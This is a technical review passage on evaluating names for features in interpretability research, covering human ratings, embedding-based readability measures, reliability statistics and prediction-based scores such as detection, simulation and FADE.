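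Searching for "and" is a poor way to find compounds. It would flag "black and white plumage", which describes a single pattern, and miss "Menu Variety", where the second idea appears only in the question. LaBo separates some compounds earlier, when it splits GPT-3's sentences. For example, it splits "The hen is brown and has a white chest" into "brown" and "white chest". The splitting model was trained on 500 sentences with hand-written answers, but it still outputs phrases such as "black body with a long, slender neck".

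The rubric in *SAEVerbalizer* treats comma-separated lists differently in its two rounds. In the first, a passage matches if it fits any item in the list. "Parking, desserts, noise" would match passages about any of the three, so only the consistency and specificity ratings could filter it out. The second round accepts a list only if its items describe one property. "Lasting, enduring, eternal states", an actual name from Neuronpedia, qualifies because its items are near-synonyms. "Parking, desserts, noise" should get a low score even if every passage matches one of the items. The rule is sensible, but it mentions only commas, so its effect on a name like "friendly and fast service" depends on how the model interprets the rule. The 50 names that people inspected had already passed both rounds, so the inspection can't show how many compound names the rule caught.

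### Human ratings of LaBo's names

Yang and colleagues asked people to judge LaBo's concepts after all the automatic steps. They sampled 20 classes from each of 11 datasets and took the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a phrase with a set of images and selected the images it described. The sets differed for the two measures:

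- Factuality is the share of selected images among ten pictures of the class that the concept is meant to describe.
- Groundability is the share of selected images among the ten pictures that CLIP considers most similar to the phrase.

Groundability is close to validity for a concept name, because it tests whether the name is true of the highest-scoring images. Annotators could also mark a phrase as nonsensical, not visual or containing unknown words. Three annotators from a pool of 477 judged each concept, and it counted as invalid if at least two agreed on the problem.

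| | LaBo | With randomly selected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unknown vocabulary | 10.2% | 10.5% |

Annotators could choose more than one problem, so the total share of invalid concepts was between 10.2% and 23.0%. Most names were therefore understandable, but annotators thought the average name described only one or two of the ten images that CLIP matched to it most closely. This low factuality is more excusable, since a name can correctly describe a class even if the feature it names isn't visible in every image. Low image quality also made the task harder on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

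The ratings were noisy. Each set included two control images from other classes, and the researchers discarded 18% of the annotations because the annotators had selected control images. Before any cleaning, pairs of annotators agreed 69.83% of the time, with no correction for chance. If that figure counts decisions about single images, the agreement may be little better than chance, because two people who each selected a fifth of the images at random would agree 68% of the time. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about any single name, though averages over many concepts can still be informative.

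The right-hand column of the table gives the results for concepts picked at random, rather than chosen to be varied and to distinguish the classes well. Random selection gave higher groundability on average, but lower groundability on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo tends to select more specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to match to images.

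## A reliability and validity test of readability measures

Yang and colleagues' annotators gave such noisy answers that no automatic measure could have matched them closely. Noise in the measure also lowers agreement. If a program scores the same concept 2 today and 4 tomorrow, at least one of those scores will disagree with people. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, therefore tested several automatic measures for noise as well as for agreement with people, using methods from psychometrics, the field that studies how well tests measure things like ability or personality.

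In this study, "readability" means how easily people can understand what a feature responds to. Raters judged tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) rather than names, so the study is closer to the work on topic models' word lists than to the tasks in which people apply a name to texts.

### Rating 200 features

The features came from the third of six layers in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Half were single neurons and half came from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has two lists of tokens. The input tokens are those in a text that contribute most to activating the feature. The output tokens are those the model is most likely to produce next when researchers replace its internal state with that feature alone.

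| Feature | Some input tokens | Some output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature with a high automatic score | north, west, east, South, northern | western, ward, bound, side |
| Autoencoder feature with a low automatic score | task, carbohydrates, radiation, musician | answer, tumor, disambiguation, stream |
| One of the highest-scoring neurons | gap, als, going, 3, mit | lement, ters, right, uki |

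Three people from the researchers' institution rated all 200 features without knowing which method each came from. For each feature, they saw 20 input tokens, 20 output tokens and ten sentences marked with the feature's activation, and they scored the input and output sides separately from 1 to 5. The guidelines counted a feature as readable if its tokens shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form, so a list of suffixes could get a 5 without sharing a topic.

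Kendall's rank correlation between pairs of the three raters averaged 0.77 for input tokens and 0.75 for output tokens, and no pair fell below 0.72. This agreement is high enough to use the ratings as a reference. The raters had similar educational backgrounds, so a more varied group might agree less.

### Measuring how similar the tokens are

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of readability measure. Two scores, UCI and UMass, count how often tokens occur together, like the coherence scores for topic models. For the GPT-4 score, GPT-4 describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature fires. The third kind compares token embeddings, and includes the measure that the researchers recommend, EmbCos. For two tokens x and y, it is their cosine similarity:

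EmbCos(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / ( |e(x)| × |e(y)| )

Here e(x) is the token's embedding vector from the language model under study, and |e(x)| is its length. To get the numerator, a program multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. A feature scores high if its top ten tokens are similar to one another.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (3, 4) for "north", (4, 3) for "south" and (4, −3) for "carbohydrates". Each vector has length 5, so the similarity of "north" and "south" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The similarity of "north" and "carbohydrates" is 0, and that of "south" and "carbohydrates" is 0.28. The average over the three pairs is 0.41, compared with 0.96 for "north" and "south" alone.

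A related measure, EmbDist, is the negative distance between the vectors, so closer tokens score higher. Unlike EmbCos, it depends on the vectors' lengths. Doubling the vector for "south" to (8, 6) would leave its cosine similarity to "north" at 0.96 but increase the distance from 1.4 to 5.4.

Embeddings can detect a relationship between words that rarely appear together. The compass feature in the table ranked first of 200 on EmbCos and third on the GPT-4 score, but 172nd on UCI. Li and colleagues attribute the low rank to texts that mention only one direction at a time.

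### Reliability

A reliable measure gives the same feature about the same score each time. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two runs of the measure on the same features. For example, GPT-4 might score all 200 features on Monday and again on Tuesday. If the scores have a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from real differences between features and 1 from random error, the expected correlation is 9 / 10 = 0.9. Li and colleagues use 0.9 as the minimum, following a standard psychometrics textbook.

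EmbCos passes this test automatically because its calculation has no random step. A program that counted the letters in each token would pass for the same reason. The GPT-4 score fell below 0.9, probably because GPT-4's output is partly random.

Subset consistency is a harder test for a deterministic measure, because the texts change. The researchers calculated each measure on ten batches of 256 text passages and combined the results with Cronbach's alpha:

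α = J / (J − 1) × (V_total − ΣV_j) / V_total

J is the number of batches, V_j is the variance of the features' scores in batch j, and V_total is the variance of the features' total scores across batches. Suppose three features score 1, 2 and 3 in each of two batches. The variance is 0.67 in each batch, and the totals of 2, 4 and 6 have a variance of 2.67, so α = 2 × (2.67 − 1.33) / 2.67 = 1. If the scores in the second batch are instead 2, 1 and 3, the totals are 3, 3 and 6, their variance is 2, and α falls to 2 × (2 − 1.33) / 2 = 0.67.

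Alpha rises with the number of batches because errors partly cancel out. With ten batches of equal variance, an alpha of 0.9 requires an average correlation between batches of only 0.47. A measure can therefore pass when researchers use all ten batches, even if its scores differ rather a lot from one batch to another.

UCI, UMass and GRAD-Loss fell below 0.9 on subset consistency. GRAD-Loss measures faithfulness, which is how much a feature affects the model's output. The GPT-4 score was also below the standard. Li and colleagues excluded all four measures from the later analysis, but still report how the GPT-4 score compares with the ratings.

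Averaging repeated runs can often fix low test-retest reliability. If one GPT-4 run had a reliability of 0.8, the average of three runs would have a reliability of 3 × 0.8 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.92. The obstacle is cost, since a single run cost about $1 per feature.

### Validity

The letter-counting program is perfectly reliable, but it does not measure readability. A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and psychometricians check this in several ways.

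Convergent validity means that different measures of the same property agree. For example, EmbCos and EmbDist should rank features similarly when both use the input tokens. The study found moderate agreement among readability measures on the same side, and an average correlation of about 0.5 among faithfulness measures. EmbCos and EmbDist agree partly because they use the same embeddings, so a flaw in the embeddings would affect both.

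Divergent validity means that measures of different properties don't agree much. A feature that fires on compass directions may be easy to understand but barely change the model's predictions, so readability should correlate only weakly with faithfulness. These correlations were between 0 and 0.3, and those between input and output readability were below 0.15. Low correlations can also come from noise, so they are evidence of divergent validity only because the measures had already passed the reliability tests. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in two other layers of Pythia-70M and in GPT-2 small, another early language model.

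Concurrent validity is agreement with an accepted reference, here the human ratings. If people find the compass feature more readable than the one that fires on "carbohydrates" and "musician", a valid measure should usually rank the two features in the same order. In the table, "input" or "output" after a measure's name shows which tokens it uses.

| Measure | Input ratings: Kendall | Pearson | Spearman | Output ratings: Kendall | Pearson | Spearman |
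|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 score | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| EmbDist, input | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| EmbCos, input | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| EmbDist, output | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| EmbCos, output | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

EmbDist did much worse than EmbCos on input tokens but nearly as well on output tokens. Differences in vector length could explain the gap on input tokens, but it is unclear why they would matter so little for output tokens.

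### The case for EmbCos

Li and colleagues recommend EmbCos as a cheap substitute for human evaluation, particularly for large numbers of features. They say it matches human judgments better than the GPT-4 score does. On input tokens, EmbCos is ahead by 0.02 on Kendall and 0.03 on Spearman, but the GPT-4 score is ahead by 0.02 on Pearson. With 200 features, an observed Pearson correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.62 to 0.76, so these differences are too small to establish which measure is better.

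The gap on output tokens is large, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-4 saw only the texts that went into the model. Its score therefore contains no direct information about the output tokens. The input version of EmbCos has the same limitation and also did badly on output ratings. A fairer test would have asked GPT-4 to judge the output tokens.

The GPT-4 score also performed about as well as EmbCos despite its random errors, which tend to lower correlations. If its reliability was 0.8, a version without those errors would have had a Pearson correlation of about 0.70 / √0.8 = 0.78 with the input ratings. Averaging several GPT-4 runs might therefore have beaten EmbCos. The better argument for EmbCos is that it costs little and can use more than 2,000 text samples per feature, compared with fewer than 100 for the GPT-4 score. One feature fired on many kinds of LaTeX code, a notation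 for typesetting documents. GPT-4 was given only a few examples and described the feature too narrowly, so its predictions were poor even though the feature had a recognisable subject.

Raters mostly gave scores from 2 to 4 and rarely used 1 or 5, which limits what either automatic measure can show. The automatic measures varied more than the ratings and differed more between neurons and autoencoder features, so a big increase in EmbCos may correspond to an improvement that readers would hardly notice. The published correlations also combine neurons with autoencoder features, so some of the agreement may come from differences between the two groups. Someone choosing among autoencoder features would need the correlation within that group.

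The main limitation of EmbCos for concept names is that, like the coherence scores for topic models, it doesn't use the name. A high score suggests only that the tokens have something in common that a name could describe.

### Newer judges and larger models

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and a very small language model. Later studies have tested parts of it under different conditions.

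*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) provides the closest comparison of embeddings with a newer model judge. It adapts the intruder test to autoencoder features, using four short passages on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't. Across 56 features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy, compared with 0.48 for a score based on embedding similarity.

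This weakens the general case for replacing a language model with embeddings, but it doesn't directly test EmbCos. The embedding score compared whole passages and was insensitive to which token made the feature fire, while EmbCos compares the tokens themselves. Claude also had the advantage of doing the same task as the people, who were the two researchers.

Other studies report agreement with newer judges in ways that are hard to compare. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators rated the same 100 features from 1 to 5, and most of their scores differed by less than 2. That standard is lenient, because two raters who picked 2, 3 or 4 at random would meet it on 78% of features. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched people in 97.3% of cases when judging feature descriptions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.74. The correlation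 is more informative, since the match rate isn't corrected for chance.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) also applied the cosine calculation to larger models, using the top ten output tokens of features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters. It combined the calculation with a measure of spelling similarity and a measure of how concentrated a feature's effect is on a few tokens. A feature counts as semantic, meaning that its tokens form a coherent group, only if it passes all three.

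A larger Llama model judged the same features without being shown the result, and its judgments agreed with this classification with an average kappa of 0.83. The sample had equal numbers of features that passed and failed, so this corresponds to raw agreement of about 91.5%. This agreement supports the combination of measures, but not cosine similarity on its own, and it was measured against another model rather than people.

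Their examples also show that a high cosine similarity can come from spelling. A feature with the tokens "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" scored 0.42, while one with "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh" scored 0.48. Both would count as readable under the 2024 rating guidelines, as "words about cold" and "words starting with ex", but a reader can learn something about a text's subject only from the first description.

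The reliability problem with model-based scores has persisted. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used newer models to write and score descriptions of about 250 features per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Its simulation score is the same kind of measure as the 2024 GPT-4 score. For its detection score, a model judge predicts only whether a feature fires somewhere in a passage. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. An ICC below 0.5 counts as poor, and one of at least 0.75 counts as good.

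| What the researchers changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Paraphrasing a description had little effect on these two scores, which suggests that they depend on its meaning rather than its exact words. But drawing new random examples from the same collection changed the scores so much that stable differences between features accounted for almost none of the variation in simulation scores. The descriptions stayed similar across conditions, so a score can change a lot even when the description barely does. Low consistency across text collections is easier to justify, because a feature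 may really be easier to describe in one kind of text than in another.

van der Ben and colleagues didn't test EmbCos. Its alpha above 0.9 in the 2024 study came from ten batches combined, which is compatible with a reliability as low as 0.47 on a single batch. That would also count as poor on the ICC scale.

Averages over many features are much more stable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated an automatic evaluation of feature descriptions five times on one autoencoder, with new random choices each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs. As with averages over topics, a stable average does not show that the score of any one name is reliable.

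## Scoring a name by whether it predicts where a feature fires

Researchers who study the internals of language models also test the name itself, which EmbCos and the coherence scores for topic models don't use. If a name is valid, anyone who knows it should be able to predict which new texts the feature fires on. For example, a feature correctly named "tennis" should fire on a report of a tennis match and not on a recipe. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so a model judge nearly always makes the predictions.

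### The scoring loop

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version of the test with four steps.

1. A program runs the language model on ten million tokens of text and records where each feature fires.
2. A second language model reads 40 short passages on which a feature fires, with the firing tokens highlighted, and writes a name for what they share.
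3. A model judge receives the name and a new set of passages. The feature fires on some of them, and the judge predicts which.
4. The program compares the predictions with the feature's actual values.

One feature fired on "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The model gave it a long name describing words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. In the published illustration, a judge given this name predicts that the feature fires on a passage about the term "regression" but not on one about a baritone.

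The choice of passages in step 2 affects the name. If the naming model is given only the passages where the feature fires most strongly, its names tend to be concise and specific but leave out weaker cases. If it is given passages from the whole range of firing strengths, the names can become too broad to be informative.

Step 3 has several versions. These are the main ones.

| Score | What the judge predicts |
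|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the feature fires on each token |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the feature fires |

The GPT-4 score that Li and colleagues tested is a kind of simulation score. Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where GPT-4 named neurons of GPT-2 and then predicted their values from the names. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual values. Suppose a tennis feature has the values 0, 0, 0, 8 and 4 on the words "She lost the tennis final". If a judge given the name "tennis" predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.875. A judge given the name "sports" could make the same predictions, because the sentence mentions no other sport, and the broader name would then score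 just as well. This may partly explain why simulation tends to favour broad names, a tendency that *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Paulo and colleagues criticize simulation for concentrating on passages where the feature fires, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. They argue that a name should work as a classifier that separates passages where the feature fires from those where it doesn't. Detection and fuzzing test this directly and take less compute than simulation.

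Comparing the two scores can show what is wrong with a name. Suppose a feature fires on the word "set" only in tennis reports, and its name is "the word 'set'". The name does well on fuzzing, because the judge can tell that "set" should be highlighted and "the" should not. It does worse on detection, because the judge also expects the feature to fire on "set the table". The name "tennis" would probably do better on detection than on fuzzing.

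Paulo and colleagues also propose two scores that don't require the judge to answer questions. Embedding scoring treats the name as a search query and measures whether passages where the feature fires are more similar to the query than other passages are. Surprisal scoring measures whether the name makes those passages more predictable to a language model. Surprisal correlates least with the other scores, and the researchers think their version could be improved.

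Detection has become a common way to compare whole autoencoders. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of eight evaluations. The test passages cover a range of firing strengths, with random passages as controls, and the score is the judge's accuracy. The same model writes the name and acts as the judge.

### How the negatives decide the score

Negatives are passages on which a feature doesn't fire, and the score depends heavily on how researchers choose them. Suppose a feature fires only on passages about tennis, but its name is "sports". The test includes ten tennis passages and ten negatives, and the judge predicts that the feature fires on every passage about sports.

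| Negatives | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random texts, one of them about sport | 10 + 9 of 20 | 95% | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 texts about other sports | 10 + 0 of 20 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Both rows use the same name and feature. The right name, "tennis", would score 100% in both tests, so a researcher who used only random negatives would see it beat a name that is far too broad by just five percentage points.

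Names that are too narrow are easier to catch. If the name is "Wimbledon" and only three of the ten tennis texts mention it, the judge misses the other seven. Accuracy is 65% with either set of negatives, as long as none of them mention Wimbledon.

The right negatives depend on what the name is for, as with Ying and colleagues' topic names. "Sports" is good enough to tell a tennis feature from one that fires on recipes, but not from one that fires on football. The name can score 50% against other sports and still be informative, since it rules out recipes. Reporting results for random and closely related negatives separately would show both what the name distinguishes and what it doesn't.

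Most tests also contain a far higher proportion of firings than ordinary text does. Suppose that a feature fires only on passages about tennis, and that 10 of 100,000 passages are about tennis and 10,000 are about sport of any kind. The name "sports" then predicts 10,000 firings, of which 10 are right, so its precision is 0.001, compared with 0.91 in the balanced test with random negatives.

The same problem affects published results. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests names for the features of a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers of a language model at once. GPT-4o judged whether individual tokens fitted each name. It accepted 88% of the tokens on which features fired most strongly and rejected 92% of those on which the features didn't fire, a true-negative rate that the paper calls specificity.

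The crosscoder keeps about 20 of its 1,536 features active on each token, so an average feature fires on about 1.3% of tokens. In 10,000 tokens, it would fire on about 130, and at the published rates the judge would accept 114 of them. The judge would also accept 8% of the other 9,870, or about 790, so only about one in eight accepted tokens would be a real firing. This matters less for the paper's purpose, which was to check that a new training method hadn't made the features harder to interpret. The crosscoder trained without that method had similar rates, 90% and 91%.

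### Names that are too broad or false

An overly broad name can go unnoticed if nobody tests it on texts that fit the name but don't make the feature fire. Three studies used different methods to find such texts.

- In SAGE, a language model proposes several names for a feature and writes sentences to test them. It then revises or rejects names depending on whether the feature fires. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, compared the results with names from Neuronpedia, the online collection of features.
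- SAEExplainer is a model trained to write names. During training, a language model writes texts that fit each candidate name, and names whose texts make the feature fire strongly serve as good examples. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, also kept plausible names that failed, so that the model could learn to avoid them.
- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the features that best separated the two classes in each of 113 labelled datasets. They then compared the features' machine-written names with the datasets' labels.

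| Name | What the tests suggest | Evidence | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| English negative contractions with "n't" | only "can't" | "won't" and "don't" gave no activation | Han and colleagues |
| coding syntax related to web development or programming | the Dart programming language | a text about HTML gave no activation | He and colleagues |
| third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | "Hates" in film titles | "The analyst checks the figures" gave no activation | He and colleagues |
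| HTML tags and their attributes | tags for superscript text | none of the texts written from the name worked | He and colleagues |
| mentions of living rooms | the English phrase "living room" | the French phrase gave no activation | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| names of researchers and scientific authors | Italy | the feature separates texts about Italy almost perfectly | Kantamneni and colleagues |

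Most of these names are true of the texts on which the feature fires. "Can't" is a negative contraction, and "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". A judge who saw only those texts would have no reason to reject the names. But the names also wrongly predict that the feature will fire on other texts.

The living-room feature shows how a limited test set can hide this. A test in English alone would have supported the name, since the feature had an AUC of 0.99 for whether the phrase was present in English sentences. AUC is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, AUC fell to 0.64.

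The name "Names of researchers and scientific authors" gets the subject wrong, which is a different kind of error. The feature had an AUC of 0.989 for texts about Italy, which makes the published name hard to believe. Labelled data can cast doubt on a name in this way, but a high AUC doesn't prove that the dataset's label is the right name. Another feature had an AUC of 0.82 for distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human writing, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

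Simulation scores may barely change when a name becomes more precise. Han and colleagues measured predictive accuracy, which is a simulation score, and generative accuracy, which tests sentences that a language model writes from the name alone. A sentence succeeds if it makes the feature fire at more than half the highest value in the feature's top ten examples. The "can't" feature comes from layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table shows averages for ten features from that layer and ten from the same layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

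| | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia names | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, SAGE names | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Neuronpedia names | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SAGE names | 0.67 | 0.68 |

On Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy tripled while predictive accuracy barely changed, again probably because of the choice of texts. The passages for predictive accuracy came from groups with high, medium and low activation, so they probably included few sentences with "won't" or "don't", and the broader name led to few visible mistakes. On GPT-OSS-20B, both measures improved, so simulation can sometimes detect bad names. With only ten features per layer, the exact values are uncertain.

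Generative accuracy has the opposite weakness of not penalizing names that are too narrow. If a feature fires on all sports and its name is "tennis", every sentence generated from the name will make the feature fire, although the name leaves out most of what the feature responds to. Methods that reward successful generation may therefore produce such names.

SAEExplainer's reward also favours names that list many possible triggers, because it depends on the single strongest activation among the texts written from a name, and each trigger adds a chance of a strong one. The name for the Dart feature mentions the language, its core library, a particular file, a class and two programming terms. A sentence containing all of these gave an activation of 135.5, while the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded was 80.6. SAEExplainer counts the higher value in its method's favour, but it may only show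 that the sentence was unusually dense with triggers.

They also found that broad names make different features look alike. Neuronpedia describes one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and another as technical terms related to databases and software development. SAEExplainer's names distinguish HTML and CSS styling from code that sets up and fills databases. In a test on 2,000 features, those with different directions in the model received similar names 15.9% of the time with Neuronpedia and 3.7% with SAEExplainer. This is useful evidence that SAEExplainer's names are more specific, though distinct names can still be wrong.

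A name that predicts firing well may still be wrong about what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) as evidence that existing scores don't accurately measure how well a name predicts the effect of changing a neuron's value. For example, a feature might fire on tennis reports without making the model more likely to write about tennis. This counts against the name only if the name is meant to describe the feature's effects rather than its inputs.

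### Separating the faults with FADE

A single score can't show whether a name is too broad, whether the feature responds to several things, or whether the feature has no effect. Puri and colleagues' framework, FADE, therefore uses four measures. It uses a language model, usually GPT-4o mini, to write and rate texts.

**Clarity** measures whether the name is precise enough to produce texts that make the feature fire. The language model writes texts that fit the name, and a program compares them with random texts:

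clarity = | 2 × P − 1 |

P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly than the random text. If this is true of 9 of 12 pairs, P is 0.75 and clarity is |2 × 0.75 − 1| = 0.5. Because of the absolute value, a feature that responds to a concept with unusually low values can also score well. Clarity in this sense does not measure whether a person understands the name.

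**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on existing texts. The language model rates each text 0 if the named concept is absent, 1 if partly expressed and 2 if clearly expressed. The program discards the texts rated 1 and compares the other two groups.

**Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether the feature's strongest activations are limited to the concept. A program sorts the texts by activation and calculates average precision:

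AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At each point in the sorted list, pⱼ is the share of texts so far that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept texts found so far. Purity differs most clearly from responsiveness when concept texts are rare. Suppose 2 of 102 texts are about tennis, and 8 of the other 100 have higher activations than both. Each tennis text has a higher activation than 92 of the 100 others, so responsiveness is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. But the feature's eight strongest activations are on texts about other things, which puts the tennis texts ninth and tenth in the list, so purity is only 0.5 × 1/9 + 0.5 × 2/10 = 0.16.

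**Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature's value makes the model write about the concept:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of the model's outputs that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting tested. If 10% of outputs mention tennis when the feature is set to zero and 55% do at the setting with the highest share, faithfulness is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

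The pattern of low values helps to locate the fault. Puri and colleagues give four examples.

| Case | Low measures | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on "under someone's belt", but its name is "belt" | clarity | The name is close but too imprecise to produce the right texts |
| The feature fires on "each" and on many unrelated words | clarity and purity | The feature is not limited to one concept |
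| The name gives the main concept of a feature that has several | purity | The name is incomplete |
| The name covers much more than the feature does | responsiveness and purity | The name is too broad |

The "belt" example shows why FADE needs both texts written from the name and existing texts. A language model given the name "belt" would probably write about leather belts, on which the feature doesn't fire. But the rating model can accept existing texts with "under his belt" as matches because they contain the word. If the sample has few texts about leather belts, responsiveness and purity stay high.

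Low faithfulness can have a different cause from low scores on the other measures. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6 because the texts on which it fires have no simple description, although its effect does. A correct name for the effect would therefore predict firing poorly. Low faithfulness is also inconclusive for neurons that suppress a concept, because FADE's measure counts only increases in the concept.

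Puri and colleagues used FADE to evaluate published names for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found low purity for many names that had high simulation scores. Among the tenth of the names with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than average, and purity was worse. The published names came from a model trained on names with high simulation scores, which may explain why simulation scores didn't separate the good names from the bad.

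They also compared four ways of naming 1,000 autoencoder features from Gemma-2.

| Source of the name | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method, which summarises the strongest firings | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words from firing texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens that the feature makes more likely | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

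Unsurprisingly, names derived from the feature's effect on the output had the highest faithfulness but the lowest clarity and responsiveness. The researchers' own method did best on the other measures, but they had used FADE to improve its instructions, so the comparison favours it.

FADE discards borderline texts, which is a weakness for judging names because vague names probably produce more of these texts than precise ones do. In a test of different rating models, GPT-4o rated 19,716 texts as clearly expressing the concept and 24,766 as partly expressing it, so discarding the second group removes more than half of the texts with any sign of the concept. There is a practical reason to discard them, since GPT-4o mini matched only 45% of GPT-4o's "partly expressed" ratings, compared with 93% of its "not expressed" ratings and 79% of its "clearly expressed" ratings. *Semantic Regexes* (2025),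 which uses FADE's measures to evaluate descriptions written in a structured language, also discards borderline texts.

### Rating only the texts that fire

Another approach uses only texts on which the feature fires. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, read these texts and rate how well the feature's name matched the highlighted part.

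| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words nearby |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the text |
| 0 | It is irrelevant |

They used about 1,000 activations for each of four features chosen for their simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations matched the names very well. Weaker ones were less specific. For example, the bridge feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest several possible reasons for this, including slightly wrong names. They consider the weak activations less important because strong ones have more influence on the model's behaviour.

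Templeton and colleagues call this measure specificity, but it tests whether the concept is present when the feature fires, which is closer to recall if we treat the name as the prediction. A tennis feature named "sports" could get a 3 on every text, because every text about tennis is about sport. The rubric in *SAEVerbalizer* also uses texts where the feature fires, but it penalizes umbrella names, so it could give "sports" a lower score.

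Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on texts that match its name, because such texts are hard to generate without bias and a feature may represent something narrower than its examples reveal. As a basic check, they tried the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature fired strongly on all of them, so, unlike the living-room feature, it isn't tied to one language.

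Their investigation of another feature shows how much a few well-chosen texts can improve a name. The feature fired on a Python program with the variable name "rihgt" instead of "right", which suggested the name "typos". It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an ordinary English sentence, so "typos" was too broad. "Typos in code" was too narrow, because the feature also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The researchers settled on a name covering a broad variety of errors in code, but noted that the feature probably doesn't fire on every kind. All three names fit misspelled variables, so more examples of those would not have shown which name was best.

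### Accurate names that people may not understand

A name can predict firing well and still mean little to a person. SAGE describes one feature as an "m-final subword detector" and adds a ranking of vowel and consonant combinations. Its name for the "can't" feature includes "localized, orthography/punctuation/newline robust" and a remark about occasional spillover. A shorter name, such as "the ending of 'can't'", would probably produce nearly the same predictions and be much easier to read.

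Simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE don't penalize length or jargon. A model judge can apply a paragraph of conditions to thousands of passages, so adding exceptions can raise a name's score even when it makes the name harder for people to use. A name can also be easy to read but wrong, as "Names of researchers and scientific authors" apparently is for the Italy feature.

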